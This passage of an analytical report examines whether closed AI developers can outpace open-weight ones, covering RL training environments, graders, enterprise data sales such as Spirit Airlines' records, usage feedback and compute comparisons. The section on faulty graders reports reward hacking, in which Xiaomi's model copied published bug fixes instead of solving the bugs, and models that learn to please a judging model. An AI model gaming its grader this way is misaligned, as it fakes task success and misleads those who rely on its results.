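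Useful tasks are therefore hard but not impossible. A model that succeeds on a task 2% of the time has a 28% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and a 73% chance in 64. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Developers may discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, so a developer's existing tasks become less useful to it as its model improves, though a rival with a weaker model could still train on them.

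In Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 25,000 attempts and roughly 3 billion tokens. The model and its tools generated that text, and the developer had to supply only the tasks, the settings and the graders.

### Where the tasks come from

Programming has a ready supply of training tasks, because public code comes with a history of bugs, fixes and tests. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe a public project that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and kept those where at least one test failed before the change and passed after it, and where nothing else broke. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remained, under 5% of the original set. Developers can make more tasks by having a model insert bugs into working code.

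For other work, developers can have a model build the whole environment. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists about 85,000 tasks for training agents. Most are in search and coding, but 4,417 come from 1,827 environments that an AI agent created. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, under spending limits that depend on the hotel's price. Finding a valid plan takes a long search, but a short program can check one immediately. The agent wrote the database, the tools, the task and the checking program, then made the task harder in stages. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

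### What more computing power buys

The largest published study of returns to reinforcement learning is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. They set aside another 1,000 problems to measure progress. The success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

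R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate after an amount C of training compute, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Khatri and colleagues found a value of B close to 2. With B = 2, a model has made 50% of its possible gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times. They also fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of one run, and its forecast for 100,000 hours closely matched the outcome.

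The ceiling depends on the method and the model. The final recipe had a ceiling of 61%. In an earlier version, computing the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, while repeated runs differed by about two points. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

If two developers train similar models on the same tasks, the curve implies that the leader's advantage in score shrinks. Suppose the leader has used four times C_mid in compute and the follower has used twice C_mid. Their scores differ by 14% of the possible gain. If both double their compute, the difference falls to 4%, even though the follower is still one doubling behind. The lag in months would stay the same if both doubled at the same pace.

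However, more compute in this study meant more passes over the same problems, so the ceiling does not show whether new tasks would help. The curve also may not hold in other environments. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that no single simple trend described the best use of compute throughout training in a video game, and argues that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary environments. That study did not use language models.

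Reinforcement learning raised the score of Xiaomi's large open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the software test DeepSWE from 58.4 to 72.6, in a run that cost $2.6 million. A smaller version went from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million. These costs include attempts, grading and weight updates, but apparently not building the tasks. DeepSWE is the public test on which open models now match closed ones, so the computing cost of reinforcement learning does not stop well-funded open developers from competing, at least in programming.

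Some of the recent gains may be hard to repeat. Khatri and colleagues note that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. A developer that starts at a few percent can make one tenfold increase and still use less compute than it did for pretraining, but a second would take several times the compute of pretraining.

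Reinforcement learning also works better on a better pretrained model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on puzzles. Models with more pretraining improved faster and reached higher scores after the same amount of reinforcement learning. A language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. If this holds at the frontier, a closed developer with a stronger pretrained model would gain more from the same tasks, so sharing the tasks alone would not close the gap.

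### What more tasks buy

In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of environments, tasks and attempts separately. They measured error as the negative logarithm of the success rate and fitted a term for each of the three, much like the data term in a pretraining scaling law. A "world" in the table is a distinct code repository, app or website.

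| What the developer doubles | Exponent | Reduction in that term |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 0.44 | 26% |
| Variants of the tools and rules within a world | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.24 to 0.27 | 15% to 17% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 7% |

The terms differ in size, so the percentages alone do not show which doubling helps most. A direct comparison gives better evidence that variety helps. The researchers kept compute and the number of environments (64) fixed, but replaced 64 variants of one code repository with eight variants of each of eight repositories. Success on unseen repositories rose from 18.0% to 26.1%. Adding tasks hardly helped when there were few environments.

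This is probably the best reason to expect archives of real companies to be valuable, since each company has its own software, customers and rules. But generated environments were a fairly good substitute for real ones. In an equal mix, a generated environment was worth about 0.7 of a real one and cost about $4 to generate. Results fell 5% below those of an all-real set only when generated environments outnumbered real ones by about nine to one. He and colleagues tested models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so both findings might change at the frontier.

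Two other studies of small models suggest that variety helps. *EnvFactory* (2026) found that training in more environments improved the use of unfamiliar tools. Going from 75 to 85 environments helped less than going from 50 to 75, but this is weak evidence of diminishing returns because the increase was smaller. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), training on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments improved results on mathematics tests more than training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems, though neither set was mathematics training.

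Skills transfer much less well to very different settings. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments at a time, including an online shop, a search tool and a simulated household. Scores in the training environment rose by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger one, but scores in the other four rose by about 3 points.

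Individual results varied widely around the average. Training the 7-billion-parameter model to search raised its shopping score from 29 to 47, because both tasks require good queries. Training it in a simple grid world instead cut the score to 10, because the grid world listed the permitted actions at every step and the model came to depend on the list. Training on all five environments together gave good results in each. Frontier models train on far more environments, so their skills probably transfer better.

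### Paying experts to define good work

A program can test whether code runs but can't directly test whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. AI developers have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write tests for such work, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It describes a marketing writer who joined a project run by Mercor, a company that sells training data, where several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot. For each question, they also wrote an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

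The ideal answer can serve as a demonstration, and the list, called a rubric, can be used for grading. In Xiaomi's environments for office work, every item on a rubric is a yes-or-no question. Programs check facts, such as values in a database, and a language model judges the more open-ended items. Xiaomi has models judge the same item repeatedly and treats disagreement as a sign that the wording is ambiguous.

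Rubrics also allow partial credit, which makes hard tasks more useful. Surge AI, another seller of training data, first trained a 122-billion-parameter model with all-or-nothing scores, and only 16.8% of tasks produced any reward in four attempts. When it scored each attempt by the share of criteria met, 82.7% did. Surge AI was testing its own product, but the effect is unsurprising, since an attempt that meets nine of ten criteria no longer scores zero.

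Pay varies widely. The marketing writer first saw an advertisement offering copywriters at least $45 an hour, while PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports an advertised rate of $400 for a civil rights attorney. At these rates, five hours of work would cost between $225 and $2,000, not including the data company's share.

### What developers spend

In September 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The report does not establish how much the company went on to spend. At the usual prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. The lower figure is nearly six times the number DeepSeek lists for V3.2. The money would buy fewer tasks if Anthropic wanted sole use of them, since Barber and Denain's interviewees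 said exclusive deals cost four to five times as much.

Many of the other published figures come from companies with something to sell. The Information took Mercor's revenue figure from a financial document, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) repeated it. The company valuations come from *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* (TrustList) and *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* (Palazzolo). The estimate for Chinese developers comes from Forbes, as reported in *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes).

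| Item | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 | Interviews by Barber and Denain, many with sellers |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | Analysts (Kourabi and Patel) |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | One interviewee |
| Compute to train on one task | about $2,400 | Mechanize, a seller |
| Mercor's revenue, first half of 2026 | $614 million | Seller's financial document |
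| Value of Mercor | $20 billion | Investors |
| Value of Fleet, which builds environments | $750 million | Investors |
| Yearly spending by six Chinese developers at US data firms | about $500 million | Press report |

Mercor's revenue is the best evidence here of large actual spending. It grew 70% in a year, and about 91% of it came from AI model developers. The revenue does not measure spending on environments alone, because Mercor also sells expert-written answers and evaluations. The valuations reflect only what investors expect. The Chinese figure covers all kinds of training data, but it shows that developers of open-weight models buy from the same industry.

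Spending is also a poor measure of how much better a model becomes. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), Chinese developers have started testing whether purchased data improves their models and blacklisted suppliers with messy data. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many copies of websites are too buggy to be useful. Their interviewees said quality control is harder than finding experts.

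Training tasks still cost a small fraction of what computing power does. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. But Kourabi and Patel point out that everyone had access to much the same pretraining text, whereas most companies that sell training environments do so under exclusive contracts. Tasks could therefore create larger differences between developers than public text did.

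### When the grader is wrong

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes and tricks. Even in programming, good graders are hard to write. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of bug-fixing problems, after checking 138 of them and finding serious flaws in 59.4%, according to Huxiu. Xiaomi checks its own tasks for such flaws by having one AI agent attempt each task four times. A second agent then compares the results with the request, looking for correct solutions that the tests reject and wrong ones that they accept.

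Models also learn to get a high score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Xiaomi found its model looking up published fixes for bugs instead of working them out. The company cut off network access, removed traces of the solutions and had another agent search for remaining loopholes. It repeated this process until the agent found no new ones, and still checked for cheating during training. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality of an environment. A small set of well-tested tasks could therefore be worth more than a large set of carelessly built ones.

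Some work has no clear standard to test against. For example, several fixes for a software bug may pass the same tests, though one is much easier to maintain. Xiaomi handles this partly by having a model compare attempts with each other, and it uses similar comparisons for the appearance of websites and slides. This extends training to more kinds of work, but the model being trained learns to produce what the judging model ranks highly, which may differ from what a customer prefers. The results of a business strategy may take years to appear, which is too long for scoring thousands of attempts.

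The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy doubts reinforcement learning but is optimistic about environments, according to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025). He has a financial interest in environments because he has invested in Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for them. If he is right about both, a developer's environments could remain valuable even if another training method replaces reinforcement learning.

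## How fast closed models could be trained on enterprise data

AI developers have begun to buy companies' internal records, but so far they have bought little compared with the public text they already use. Developers can also learn from how customers use their products, and companies can train models on their own records and keep those models private. Purchases and product use could both widen the score gap between closed and open-weight models, and product use could do so sooner. Companies' private training mostly favours open-weight models.

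### The Spirit Airlines sale

Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier, stopped flying on 2 May 2026 and sold its remaining assets in bankruptcy. Google won the August auction for its business records with a $10 million bid, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*. The records include about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams chat messages, along with spreadsheets, presentations and project documents. ITPro's *Google just spent $10 million in an auction for Spirit Airlines data* also lists about 30 million lines of code among the records and puts the opening bids at around $5 million.

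Mercor, which sells training data, made the second-highest bid, at $7.5 million. It told reporters that it licenses companies' operational data to AI labs. If it had won, several developers might have trained on Spirit's records, possibly including some that publish their weights. The sale agreement lets Google share the data with third parties, but Google has little reason to help its rivals.

Part of the archive's value lies in the links between records. In an example from 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a support ticket records that an employee can't log in to a website, engineers discuss the cause in a chat, an email gives the solution, and a code change fixes the fault. Together these show how people got from a problem to a solution, which public text rarely does. Constantin's *Spirit Airlines data* (2026) reports that whoever removes the personal details from Spirit's records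 must keep such links intact, for example by using the same substitute for a person's name everywhere.

The flight attendants' union objected but did not try to stop the sale. In a filing quoted in *‘Adding insult to injury’* (Hong, 2026), the union asked for confidentiality and complained that the agreement protected customers better than employees. Google then accepted stricter terms, agreeing to leave out health records, drug and alcohol tests, safety and disciplinary records and identity documents, and not to try to identify anyone. The union withdrew its objection, and Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*).

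A judge approved the sale three months after the auction, but Google must still wait for the data. A contractor has to remove personal details and assess the risk that someone could identify passengers or employees. An independent reviewer must examine that assessment before the contractor can certify the data, according to Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*. The records are unlikely to influence a Google model before 2027.

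### A growing market in company records

Most sellers so far are much smaller than Spirit. SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, launched a marketplace for their data in April 2026. By then it had handled nearly 100 sales in a year and recovered over $1 million for founders, according to Futurism's *Whale Fall*. By October it had passed 150 sales and expected to return more than $10 million by the end of the year, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder got about $25,000 for his crypto startup's code and expected perhaps $15,000 more for its files and chats. The captioning company cielo24 sold 13 years of chats, emails and tickets, according to beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*.

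SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) cites estimates that startup shutdowns have recently risen by 26% to 56% a year. It also describes a programme at Turing, an AI training company, that buys the code, design documents and internal wikis of defunct startups.

Buyers now also approach companies that are still in business. WIRED saw brokers' emails that offered one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for documents, emails, chats and tickets, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). Eight days after the software startup Warmly announced its sale to a larger company, Mercor offered it up to $300,000 for similar records. Warmly's founder turned down Mercor and several other buyers. In June, Google invited some Android developers to sell it their apps' code on non-exclusive terms, which let them sell the same code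 to Google's rivals.

The broadest figure on growth comes from Protege, which helps companies judge whether they can sell their data. 财联社 reports that Protege had handled at least $100 million of deals by August 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025.

### How much text the records contain

The public counts of Spirit's archive are in messages, so converting them to tokens takes some assumptions. Suppose the average email has 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and the average chat message has 30:

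100 million × 200 + 500 million × 30 = 35 billion tokens

That is 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run, for about $290 per million tokens.

Adding the shared documents roughly doubles the total. Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026) reports 20.6 million of them, which at 2,000 tokens each would add about 41 billion tokens.

The archive may be much larger than this. SmarterArticles cites a court filing from November that lists about 1.9 billion emails, 664 million Teams items and 91 million files, although Smalley still gave the lower counts after the ruling. The higher email count may include each recipient's copy of the same message, which would add little new text.

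| What the estimate includes | Tokens | Share of a 15-trillion-token run | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails and chats, August count | 35 billion | 0.2% | $290 |
| The same, with 20.6 million documents | 76 billion | 0.5% | $130 |
| Emails and chats, November count | 400 billion | 2.7% | $25 |
| The same, with 91 million files | 582 billion | 3.9% | $17 |

All four rows probably overstate the amount of usable text, because replies quote earlier messages and Google agreed to leave out some kinds of record. They also understate the price, because Google pays for removing personal details in addition to its bid. But they leave out databases. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google buys Spirit Airlines data for AI training for just $10 million* mentions billions of flight pricing records, which could help a developer build a realistic simulated airline.

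The archive would be very expensive as ordinary pretraining text, at $290 per million tokens. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a million tokens takes about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which costs around 40 cents on a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Buying enough text for a 15-trillion-token run at Spirit's price would cost $4.3 billion.

The price looks more reasonable if Google wants the archive as a source of reinforcement learning tasks. Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, so $10 million would buy 5,000 to 50,000 of them. Google would break even if it extracted one good task from every 12,000 to 120,000 messages, not counting the cost of building environments and graders.

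### What a small collection can add

A small collection can also matter in pretraining if the developer repeats it. Sedova and colleagues studied this in more than 2,000 training runs that mixed scarce text, such as German, with plentiful web text. The number of passes over the scarce text is

r = h × D_total / D_target

where h is the share of training tokens that come from the scarce collection, D_total is the length of the whole run in tokens, and D_target is the number of distinct tokens in the collection.

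The best results came from as many as 15 to 20 passes. When a model trains only on repeated text, the usual advice is to stop at about four. Mixing in web text allows more repetition because it gives the model new material to learn from, which delays overfitting.

Their scaling law discounts the repeats with Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. The result is D_T, the number of fresh tokens that all the passes over the scarce text are worth. The law then estimates the loss from it:

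D_eff = (1 − h) × D_total + τ × D_T

L = E + A / D_eff^α + γ × h

As before, τ is the number of ordinary tokens that one scarce token is worth, and D_eff is the effective amount of data. L is the loss on the scarce text. The last term penalizes giving one source too large a share of the training run, and E, A, α and γ are constants the researchers fitted.

Fifteen passes over Spirit's 35 billion tokens of emails and chats would take up 525 billion tokens, or 3.5% of a 15-trillion-token run. If R* in Muennighoff and colleagues' formula is again 15, those passes are worth about 354 billion tokens of fresh company records. Leaving aside the penalty, they would help more than the web text they displaced only if τ were above about 1.5. If τ were 10, they would raise the effective amount of data by 20%, from 15 trillion to 18 trillion tokens.

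That gain would apply to text like Spirit's. If the archive's tokens counted as ordinary ones, training on them would lower the loss on general text by only about 0.00005, using Hoffmann and colleagues' constants. A closed developer with exclusive archives could therefore widen the score gap on office work while barely changing the gap on the ECI.

Applying the law to frontier models is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the study had only 805 million parameters. Larger models reached a lower loss but overfitted sooner, so the best number of passes fell with model size, although it rose with longer training. Even mixtures chosen with the law wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens compared with the best mixture, though those chosen with a law that counted repeated tokens as new wasted 88%.

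### How many archives would matter by 2031

Suppose a frontier model in 2031 trains on 100 trillion tokens, and its developer wants 10% of them to come from company records. That is a generous share. For the smallest German collection, the best share in Sedova and colleagues' experiments was between 1.9% and 9.5%, depending on the size of the model. The number of archives depends mainly on how often the developer can repeat them:

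| Passes over the records | Distinct tokens needed | Archives of 35 billion tokens | Archives a year, 2027 to 2031 | Total cost at $10 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 trillion | 286 | 57 | $2.9 billion |
| 4 | 2.5 trillion | 71 | 14 | $710 million |
| 15 | 0.67 trillion | 19 | 4 | $190 million |

A leading developer could afford any of these. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in a single year. Finding 57 sellers the size of Spirit each year would be harder, because large companies rarely go bankrupt and startups have far smaller archives.

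Operating companies produce more than enough text, so the limit is how many of them will agree to sell it. An office worker who sends 20 emails and 40 chat messages on each of 230 working days writes about 1.2 million tokens a year. A hundred million such workers would write about 120 trillion tokens a year, which is comparable to the entire stock of usable public text after duplicates are removed.

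Protege's figures allow a rough projection. At Spirit's price, $100 million buys about 350 billion tokens. If that amount doubled every year from 2026, a single buyer who took everything would have enough tokens for the 10% share during 2027 if it trained on them fifteen times, or during 2030 if it trained on them once. Several developers would compete for the records, so each would reach that share later. The projection relies on one company's growth over one year, and Protege's deals may include other kinds of data.

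People who sell company data expect faster growth. One person involved in the brokers' offers told WIRED that such sales would become more common than advertising as a source of revenue. The prediction has no date and depends on ordinary companies wanting to sell. The brokers claimed in emails that AI laboratories spend more than $45 billion on private data. At Spirit's price, that would buy about 157 trillion tokens, more than the usable public web contains. Mercor took in only $614 million in the first half of 2026. If the $45 billion figure is right at all, most of the money must go to things other than company archives.

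### Whether real records work better

MIT Technology Review found that no company had published tests comparing real company records with other training data, according to Newsroom America. The Spirit auction shows that three bidders expected the records to be useful, but not that they were right, and $10 million is a small sum for Google to spend on an experiment.

The amount of text in an archive is probably a poor guide to its value. Nick Heiner, who leads work on training environments at Surge AI, told the magazine that one company's chat history can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined. He looks for varied, detailed conversation. Sunset, another company that winds down startups, prices archives partly by how the team used its software, as well as by headcount, age and volume, according to SmarterArticles.

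The closest published evidence comes from He and colleagues, who found that small models benefit from varied environments, most of which can be generated. If office work follows the same pattern, developers would need data from some real companies but could generate much of the remaining variety. Company archives would then be useful, but owning many more of them than a rival would bring only a limited advantage.

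Futurism asks whether a failed company's records are good preparation for business. The company's failure matters little for many tasks, because a bankrupt airline can still have fixed its computers and paid its invoices correctly. It matters more for pricing or strategy, where a model that imitates employees could learn to repeat their mistakes. A developer can avoid some of this by scoring outcomes instead of training the model to copy employees, but old emails often don't record the outcomes.

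A fair test would train one copy of a model on tasks from real companies and another on the same number of tasks from generated companies, then try both at a company neither had seen. Any large developer could run this test privately, and one that got a good result would have commercial reasons not to publish it. The lack of published tests is therefore only weak evidence against the value of real company records.

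### What could slow the sales

A company's archive contains material that belongs to others. Springshot, a software supplier, objected to the Spirit sale because some of the data might be its intellectual property, according to Law360's *Spirit Data Sale To Google Draws Objection From Springshot*. Contracts with customers and suppliers often require confidentiality, and dozens of people may have contributed to a single codebase. Checking ownership and confidentiality takes time, and a buyer that skips the checks may have to remove data from a model it has already trained.

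Working companies also have more to lose than bankrupt ones, because their records contain prices, plans and negotiating positions that a competitor might extract from a trained model. Closed developers can at least watch for such attempts, which gives them an advantage with cautious sellers. Some companies will still refuse every developer, as Warmly did.

Privacy law is a fairly weak obstacle to such sales in the United States. Most American privacy laws exclude workers, according to *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers' Data. That Can't Fly* by Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026). Both are lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that supported a union in court over the Spirit deal. Spirit's employees got extra safeguards after the union went to court and 121 members of Congress criticised the deal. Most American workers have no union, and a small startup's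 sale attracts no such attention. The EU's data protection law covers employees, so similar sales should be harder there.

Removing names does not reliably make records anonymous. In a letter to Google and Spirit, published by the Office of Rep. Hoyle (2026), members of Congress warn that AI systems can combine apparently unrelated details to identify someone. For example, a work schedule, a home airport and a complaint about a particular flight might together point to one person. The links between records make this easier, and they are also much of what makes the archive useful for training.

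A model trained on an email fifteen times is more likely to memorise it than one trained on it once. Repeating a small archive enough for it to matter in pretraining therefore raises the risk that the model will reveal its contents. Developers can reduce that risk by rewriting the records or building tasks from them, but this loses some of the original detail.

### Learning from customers' use

When someone uses a model at work, the company that developed it may be able to see the request, the model's attempt and what the person did next. If a programmer keeps the suggested code, the attempt probably succeeded, and if they rewrite it, the new version shows what the model should have done. This gives the company new, realistic tasks every day, with some of the grading already done.

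The amount of enterprise data could quickly exceed any dataset on sale. If ten million people each gave an assistant 5,000 tokens of work a day, they would supply 50 billion tokens daily, more than all of Spirit's emails and chats by the August count.

Developers' own terms limit how much enterprise data they can train on. As of the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promised not to train on business customers' data by default. All three could train on consumers' conversations unless the user opted out, a policy Anthropic had adopted just that autumn. The restriction on business data covers much of the most useful material for teaching models office work, though some of it probably reaches developers when people use personal accounts for their jobs.

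Companies can change such terms much faster than they can buy archives. In March 2026 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store code, updated its terms to let it train on individual users' exchanges with its Copilot assistant unless they opted out. GitHub said it did not train on the private code stored on its site, according to SmarterArticles. Private code can still enter training, however, if an individual user shares it with Copilot. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) points out that few rules directly govern how a chatbot could exploit what people tell it, so companies' promises matter more.

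A sudden change is less likely for business customers, because they have contracts and could switch to another provider. A developer could instead offer them a discount in return for permission to train on their data. If many accepted, this would probably be the fastest way for enterprise data to reach closed models on a large scale.

Closed developers would gain more from such permission because more people use their models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models accounted for about 80% of use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. That share has probably fallen, since eight of the ten most-used models there in August 2026 had open weights. But people often use closed models through the developer's own app or interface, which OpenRouter's figures don't count.

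Open developers also see only part of how their own models are used. If a company downloads Kimi K3 and runs it on its own machines, Moonshot learns nothing from that use. The same is usually true when another firm hosts the model. Moonshot does learn from its own subscribers, so publishing weights doesn't cut off all its feedback.

An 80% share would give closed developers as a group four times as much feedback as open ones, if both groups could train on all of theirs. The exponents that He and colleagues report for the number of training tasks suggest that four times as many tasks would cut the part of the error that depends on that number by 28% to 31%. That would be a noticeable score gap in the kinds of work customers do. However, the exponents come from small models, and much of the feedback repeats what a developer already has. A single closed developer also has only part of the group's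 total.

The effect on the lag could be larger than the effect on scores. If use doubled every year and the shares stayed the same, open developers would be two years behind closed ones in the amount of feedback they receive, even if the difference in scores was modest. They can make up for missing feedback with generated tasks or paid experts, so the overall lag should be much shorter.

### Companies that train their own models

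Open weights suit companies that want to train a model on their own records, as BOE did for its factories, because the records don't have to leave the company. When a closed developer offers such training as a service, the company has to send its records to the developer or the developer's cloud partner and can't take the trained weights elsewhere.

The computing cost is small. Under the same chip assumptions as before, one pass over 35 billion tokens with a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 7,000 chip-hours and cost $14,000. A real project would cost several times more, because the company would have to mix in general text to preserve the model's other skills and would probably need more than one attempt. The company would also need engineers who know how to train a very large model, and many companies have none.

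Reinforcement learning costs more, but specialised companies already use it on open models. Cognition, which makes coding tools, used it to train SWE-2.1 from one of Moonshot's open-weight models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Developer tools*. Such companies can see how customers use their products and, if their terms allow it, can train an open model on feedback that closed-model developers never receive.

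Most of these gains would change neither the lag nor the score gap, because a model that a company trains for its own staff is not publicly available. Such training could still make open models more useful in real work than their test scores suggest, probably most of all in narrow, repetitive jobs such as sorting a particular firm's insurance claims. It is less likely to make up for a large difference in general ability, like the 52 points by which Ergo trailed the best closed model on Amazon's very long tasks.

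Closed models can also use a company's records without training on them, by searching the files and reading the relevant pages before answering. OpenAI is reportedly building a data platform called Athena so that its agents guess less about what a business's data means, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Looking up facts that change often, such as stock levels or contract terms, works better than training on them, because a trained model retains the old values. Training is more useful for habits that are hard to write down, such as how a firm's engineers diagnose a fault.

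Searching also makes it easier to switch models. When a better closed model comes out, a company can connect it to the same files the same day. A company that has trained an open model must wait for a better open model and then repeat the training and testing, or keep using one that falls further behind.

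## Computing power and AI-assisted research as sources of a closed lead

Closed developers have a much larger lead in computing power than in data. So far this lead has kept their models ahead but has not visibly widened the gap, and open developers have matched those models using a fraction of the compute. That could change if AI takes over more of the research, because developers could then use computing power to run AI researchers as well as experiments.

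### Training compute compared

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of some models and labels each estimate as confident, likely or speculative:

| Model | Access | Released | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | February 2025 | 33 | Likely | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | Open-weight | May 2025 | 4.0 | Confident | 142.2 |
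| Grok 4 (xAI) | Closed | July 2025 | 500 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Closed | September 2025 | 15 | Speculative | 144.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open-weight | December 2025 | 4.2 | Likely | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | Open-weight | December 2025 | 4.4 | Likely | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | January 2026 | 5.8 | Likely | 148.2 |

The open-weight models each took between 4 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, while the closed ones took between 15 and 500 × 10^24. More compute does not reliably mean a higher score, even among closed models. Grok 4 apparently took over seven times as much compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored 2.6 points higher.

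Figures for later models are rougher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, it used about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the estimate for GPT-5. The outside guess for Claude Mythos Preview, released the same month as V4-Pro, is 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times V4-Pro's figure.

### Why Kimi K2.5 needed so little

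Kimi K2.5 came within 1.8 points of GPT-5's score 5.7 months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. Better methods explain part of this, because the compute needed for a given capability falls every year. If it falls threefold a year, it falls by this factor in 5.7 months:

3^(5.7/12) ≈ 1.7

Dividing 11.4 by 1.7 leaves a factor of nearly 7 to explain. The lower score accounts for some of that. If the frontier gains 15 points a year while training compute grows fivefold, 1.8 points are worth a factor of 1.4 to 2.0 in compute, depending on how fast methods improve. The table shows what remains under different estimates of the yearly fall:

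| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall over 5.7 months | Left to explain | Left after allowing for the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| 6-fold | 2.3 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| 10-fold | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 60-fold | 7.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Only the highest estimate resolves the puzzle, and it may be circular because it comes from tracking the cheapest model to reach each level.

The same pattern appears in a pair of models with firmer estimates, so it probably isn't due only to the speculative figure for GPT-5 being too high. DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet after three months with about an eighth of the compute. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, a factor of about 6 remains unexplained. Even if it falls tenfold a year, a factor of 4.6 remains.

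Tuning to public tests could explain some of the rest. On CAISI's own tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched GPT-5 about eight months later with about a seventh of the compute. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, a factor of 3.3 remains unexplained, roughly half as much as for Kimi K2.5 on the ECI. This comparison is only suggestive, because an earlier open model might also have matched GPT-5 on CAISI's tests.

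Better training data and copying from closed models could both contribute to what is left, since each lets a developer reach a given score with less compute of its own. Published figures don't show how much each contributed.

### What lag a compute advantage should produce

In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert finds it surprising that closed models' lead did not grow, given how much more compute their developers have for training and research. He thinks open developers have enough computing power and plenty of talent to keep pace on established benchmarks. But he also thinks closed models are more robust than open models with similar scores, in ways that benchmarks miss, and he still expects American developers of closed models to pull clearly ahead.

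His surprise is less puzzling if the compute advantage has stayed roughly constant as a ratio. Suppose closed developers always have ρ times as much training compute as open ones, and both use equally good methods. If compute grows by a factor g each year and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor s, the lag in years is

L = ln(ρ) / (ln(g) + ln(s))

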